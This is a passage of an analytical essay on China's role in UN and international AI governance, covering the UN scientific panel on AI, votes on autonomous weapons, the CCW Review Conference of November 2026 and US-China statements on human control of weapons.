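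The two UN institutions that followed came from a different text, the Global Digital Compact, in which all members agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The Assembly settled the details without a vote in August 2025. The panel is to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits every year, and governments are to discuss its findings at the dialogue. Both are limited to civilian AI. China supported them, but so did many other countries, and Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations.

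The consensus broke down over the panel's members. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved 40 experts "overwhelmingly" over strong US objections, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Particle News' *UN General Assembly appoints 40-member scientific panel on AI* gives the count as 117 to 2. The United States, which had asked for the vote, argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. Only Paraguay joined it in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of a Russian member of the panel.

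China did not gain special influence over the panel. The Republic reported that two of the members are Chinese, Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the cloud-computing expert Wang Jian, and two are American. The members serve until February 2029, and their assessments do not bind governments. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. By November 2026, delegations were already arguing about who could afford to attend the New York meeting.

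China made a more ambitious proposal in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang announced plans for a World AI Cooperation Organization at an AI conference in Shanghai. The organisation would coordinate cooperation and help developing countries with AI, and China suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Because it would be a separate body based in China, Beijing would have more influence over its staff and agenda than over a panel chosen by the Assembly. This is somewhat at odds with China's insistence that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance, though Chinese officials say the organisation would complement the UN's work.

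### The vote on a Russian draft

In November 2026, Russia tried to get the Assembly to endorse Russia's view of these institutions by submitting a draft to the Second Committee, which handles economic questions. The draft supports the work of the panel and the dialogue, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. It also states that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries or companies, calls for wider access for developing countries and excludes military uses, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik. All of this is close to what the Assembly accepted without a vote in China's 2024 resolution.

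This time the committee split, approving the draft by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release. Sputnik reports the same votes for and against but 42 abstentions. Neither report lists China's vote, so the result is evidence of how the Assembly had changed since 2024, but not of what China wanted.

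The opponents gave different reasons. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, dismissed such arguments as excuses for delay. He said Western countries would not accept even a simple text on sharing technology.

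Some of the division had little to do with AI. The committee held recorded votes on 12 of its 13 texts that day, and the United States opposed even one on sand and dust storms because it referred to meetings in Tehran. But only three states voted against that text, while 57 voted against Russia's. Many Western governments that had accepted China's AI resolution in 2024 did not accept Russia's, probably in part because Russia wrote it.

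Developing countries were not united behind Russia either. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue. Zambia, China's partner in the Group of Friends, abstained and said that nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next dialogue. The full Assembly is due to take up the draft in December 2026.

### Why China chose the Assembly

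China's official explanation is that the gap between rich and poor countries in AI is growing, and that the UN is, in Fu's words, "the most representative and most inclusive international forum". The gap is real. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven international efforts to govern AI and found that 118 countries, most of them developing, took part in none. The Assembly's president said that 128 delegations raised AI in the general debate of September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change. A government that cared about unequal access would have good reason to bring the subject to the Assembly.

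A government that wanted votes would also take this approach. Developing countries are a large majority in the Assembly, and no great power can veto what they support. The approach asks little of them and offers training and a say in the rules. The 2024 resolution had more than 140 sponsors, which suggests that this was popular. The peaceful-uses votes suggest that its appeal has limits, since dozens of the same countries abstained or did not vote when the subject was export controls.

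Opposition to those controls is China's longest-documented motive. China raised export restrictions in the Assembly in 2021, before the United States had restricted AI chips and before generative AI had made the subject popular, and has raised them again in every version of the resolution since. Fu attacked an American investment rule when the capacity-building text was adopted, and Guo spoke about export controls when he welcomed the vote of December 2026. But the AI resolution of 2024 was a poor way to get the controls lifted, which suggests that China had other aims too. To win American support, China settled for a phrase that requires nothing of the United States.

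Lederer saw both rivalry and cooperation in the two resolutions of 2024. She wrote that both governments were determined to be key players in shaping the technology's future. The timing supports her, as China put forward its own resolution within months of co-sponsoring the American one. The proposed organisation in Shanghai is stronger evidence that China wants to help write the rules. But the two governments also supported each other's texts, and Fu thanked the United States for its "positive role".

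These motives are compatible. Wider access to AI would help poorer countries, and it would also weaken the case for export controls and create customers for Chinese companies. We can't infer Beijing's main motive from its choice of the Assembly, which serves all of them. China's spending would be better evidence. Seminars, meetings in New York and resolutions are cheap. Advanced chips are expensive and scarce, including in China because of the American controls, so a large and lasting offer of computing power to poor countries would be hard to explain as a bid for votes alone.

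## China's votes and statements on military AI since 2023

In 2023, China and many other governments began to treat AI as more than a weapons issue. SIPRI writes that AI became an international concern in its own right that year, and that the CCW was no longer the only forum for diplomatic talks about it. China has since dealt with military AI in the First Committee in New York, in the CCW in Geneva, at summits outside the UN and in talks with the United States.

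### Votes in the First Committee

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, in December 2023 and has voted on the subject every autumn since. In 2024 it also adopted a resolution on military AI in general, 79/239, which the Netherlands and South Korea had proposed. The figures below are for the First Committee.

| Draft | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia | China |
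|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (became 78/241) | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Against | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 (became 79/62) | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Against | Not against |
| Military AI, 2024 (became 79/239) | 165 | 2 | 6 | For | Against | Not against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against | Not against |
| Autonomous weapons, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Against | Not against |

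"Not against" means that China voted in favour, abstained or took no part. Russia opposed all five drafts, and the United States changed sides in 2025. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) names the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea as the opponents in October 2026. The writer, Magnus Løvold, works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

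China's preference for the CCW may explain its abstention in 2023. In resolution 78/241 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect every government's views on autonomous weapons, and a year later it set up consultations in New York for all UN members. Both steps moved part of the work from Geneva, where China has a veto, to the Assembly, where it does not. By abstaining, China could avoid endorsing the move without siding with Russia. The 2026 draft did not raise this problem, because its sponsors wanted the CCW itself to "advance to negotiations on an instrument".

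In October 2025 China told the First Committee that it supported negotiating a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", according to the statement published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In the Chinese text, China said that states must first agree on the definition and scope. This is weaker than its position of April 2018, when it said it wanted to negotiate and conclude a protocol. States have argued about the definition since the talks began, partly because China's own definition is so narrow. In a body that works by consensus, any party can prevent these conditions from being met by refusing to agree.

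### The 2025 papers compared with 2021

Resolution 79/239 invited governments to send the Secretary-General their views on military AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied in April 2025 with *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), which cited China's 2021 paper and repeated much of it. China again asked major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, and said that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control". It also repeated its requests for fewer civilian casualties, less proliferation and "tiered and categorized management", and its warning against using AI to pursue hegemony.

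Some of the changes were improvements. China proposed a system for testing and assessing military AI according to its level of risk, which is more practical than anything in the 2021 paper. It also wrote that military uses of AI should respect human dignity and human rights, and replaced its earlier reference to "national or regional ethical norms" with one to the "common values of humanity". But it still left laws and ethical guidelines to each country, "based on their national conditions", and did not suggest that countries share their test results with one another.

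In 2021 China had also asked states to try to ensure that humans can suspend a weapon at any time, and to keep people involved throughout the weapon's life cycle. Its 2025 submission made neither request. China no longer called for a "universal international regime", only for "governance frameworks" with broad participation. It had earlier complained about technology barriers, but now said only that risk reduction should not hinder innovation and peaceful uses. The submission did not mention autonomous weapons by name or propose any ban.

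China's paper for the CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 contains even less. The meeting lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, so governments commented mainly in written papers. China (2025) submitted its paper after the deadline. It devoted one of nine paragraphs to military AI and wrote more about landmines, including its help with clearing them in more than 40 countries. It wanted the expert group to make "substantive progress as soon as possible", but did not repeat the support for a binding instrument that it had expressed in New York a month earlier.

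Chinese officials repeatedly stressed human control in 2026. In March a reporter asked the defence ministry about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Spokesman Jiang Bin replied that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control to avoid "technological runaway", according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). At UN talks on military AI in June, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called the military use of AI an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). This view allows for rules on how armies use AI, but hardly for keeping it out of war.

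### The summits in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea also started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which are held outside the UN and produce non-binding texts. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States both endorsed a general "call to action". At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action". China sent a delegation but did not endorse the blueprint.

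Neither China nor the United States endorsed the declaration of the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries did, BTW Media reported. The declaration emphasised human control over AI systems, clear military command and thorough risk assessment. China had called for human control and risk assessment in its own papers, so those principles don't easily explain its refusal. Its preference for working through the UN can't fully explain it either, because China endorsed the earlier text in The Hague.

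Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* says the United States refused because it feared losing its lead in military AI and did not want to write standards with China. China may have reasoned similarly about its own weapons. It has endorsed only the earliest and most general of the three texts.

### The expert group's report of September 2026

In Geneva, the Group of Governmental Experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to discuss what an agreement might contain. China was not prominent in the discussion. It was not among the five countries that spoke at least ten times at the March 2026 session, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By the last morning of the final session, in September, 76 states had said that the group's text could serve as a basis for negotiations.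 Seventy of them were among the CCW's 128 parties.

The group adopted its report by consensus. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told states the following week that the report contained a description of autonomous weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility. He called it "a monumental result", but Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse its contents without deciding whether they would become a treaty.

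At this preparatory meeting, China said it favoured new rules for emerging technologies and wanted states to agree on a plan of work, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). The next day it welcomed the report and said it expected the conference to reach "a mutually acceptable mandate", according to the United Nations transcript of that session.

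Other delegations took clearer positions. Sri Lanka asked for an explicit mandate to negotiate a binding agreement, and Austria said another round of discussion would solve nothing. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion. China was closer to Sri Lanka on the need for rules, but a consensus mandate also needed Russia's agreement.

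### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, had proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish in 2027.

Most states supported a negotiation, but Russia and the United States did not. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was enough, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide how to control its own. The two governments had earlier said they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines, according to Løvold. At the conference, the other states weakened the proposal step by step to win them over, as Løvold recounts in *Russia and the United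 States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026):

- At the start of the week, states were discussing a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, every operative part was in square brackets, the mark for disputed text. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".
- On Friday, the protocol became a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what the term meant.
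- During the night, it became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, states considered negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those last words and to "negotiate".
- By 3:30, both were gone.

The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States have until 2028 to do so, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The instrument could be a protocol or voluntary guidelines, and any party can block a protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Secretary-General Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW.

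The best available report of China's position that week is Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian article. It lists China, Iran, and the European and NATO states among those that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. It quotes no Chinese delegate and does not specify what the protocol would cover. It also lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that resisted a binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement, so some of the "willing" states were willing only in a loose sense, and China may have been too.

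China's statements in September are firmer evidence and are consistent with the report. China was prepared to discuss rules and did not lead the opposition to them. But neither account shows that China pressed Russia to accept a negotiation, and Løvold does not mention China in his account of the final night. Because Russia kept refusing, China never had to decide whether to accept a protocol with a broad definition.

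### Would the rules China supports bind it?

Critics have long suspected, with good reason, that China supports only rules that would not require it to give anything up. The ban it proposed in 2018 covered only use, and its five-part definition would exempt almost any weapon an army might want. China has not publicly abandoned that definition, and it has since made its support for a treaty depend on agreement about the definition. It also declined to endorse the last two summit texts.

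*Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published in August 2026 by the Canadian think tank CIGI, accuses both China and the United States of abandoning efforts to prevent the worst outcomes of AI warfare. It also says that China is far ahead in some areas of capability. If so, China would have more to lose from a broad ban than it did in 2018.

China's behaviour since 2023 is less consistent with the charge. It has not voted against any of the five drafts, although a no vote would have done it little harm once the United States had joined Russia in opposing them. In September 2026 it also joined the consensus on the expert group's report, which it could have blocked. SIPRI says autonomous weapons are commonly described as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Earlier drafts of the expert group's text used a similar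 description and did not require the weapon to be unstoppable or indiscriminate. If China accepted such wording, it agreed to a broader definition than its own, though the report leaves states free to reopen the question.

China's 2022 proposal to ban some weapons and regulate others is also fairly ordinary in structure. SIPRI found growing support for this "two-tiered" approach in 2024. States disagree over which weapons to ban and who should regulate the rest. China and Russia would both leave regulation largely to national governments, though Russia sees no need for new law.

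The charge is right about the treaty China has proposed. It is less certain that China would reject a stricter one, because Russia and the United States have opposed every attempt to negotiate one. The talks due to end in 2028 could settle this if states propose a ban on weapons that China is likely to build, such as drones that choose human targets without approval. China would then have to accept the ban, block it or rely on another state to block it.

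China's support alone would not be enough to produce a treaty. Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, said in Beijing in 2026 that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current political climate, the South China Morning Post reported. He also said countries broadly agreed on some principles, including human control over the use of force.

### Human control in talks with the United States

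China and the United States reached their clearest understanding on military AI outside the UN, at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, where Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which contained a similar sentence, so its objection was probably not to human control of nuclear weapons.

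The understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which both countries already had strong reasons to keep under human control. It does not prevent either country from using AI to detect an incoming attack or to advise the leader who decides. It also does not apply to conventional weapons, and it gives neither side a way to check the other's systems.

Xi and President Donald Trump met in Shenzhen in November 2026, in the same week as the Review Conference. According to Bot Mutiny, the United States said that they had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. This statement went beyond nuclear weapons, but it described a discussion, not a commitment, and the United States remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty in Geneva. China would have conceded little by agreeing, because its defence ministry had already called for human control of all relevant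 weapon systems in March.

Human control is also a loose term. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets has some control over the attack, whether he checks each target for an hour or a few seconds. The two governments would need to agree on how much time and information the officer must have, and whether he can stop the attack once it has begun. China asked states in 2021 to work towards that last safeguard, but left it out of its April 2025 submission.
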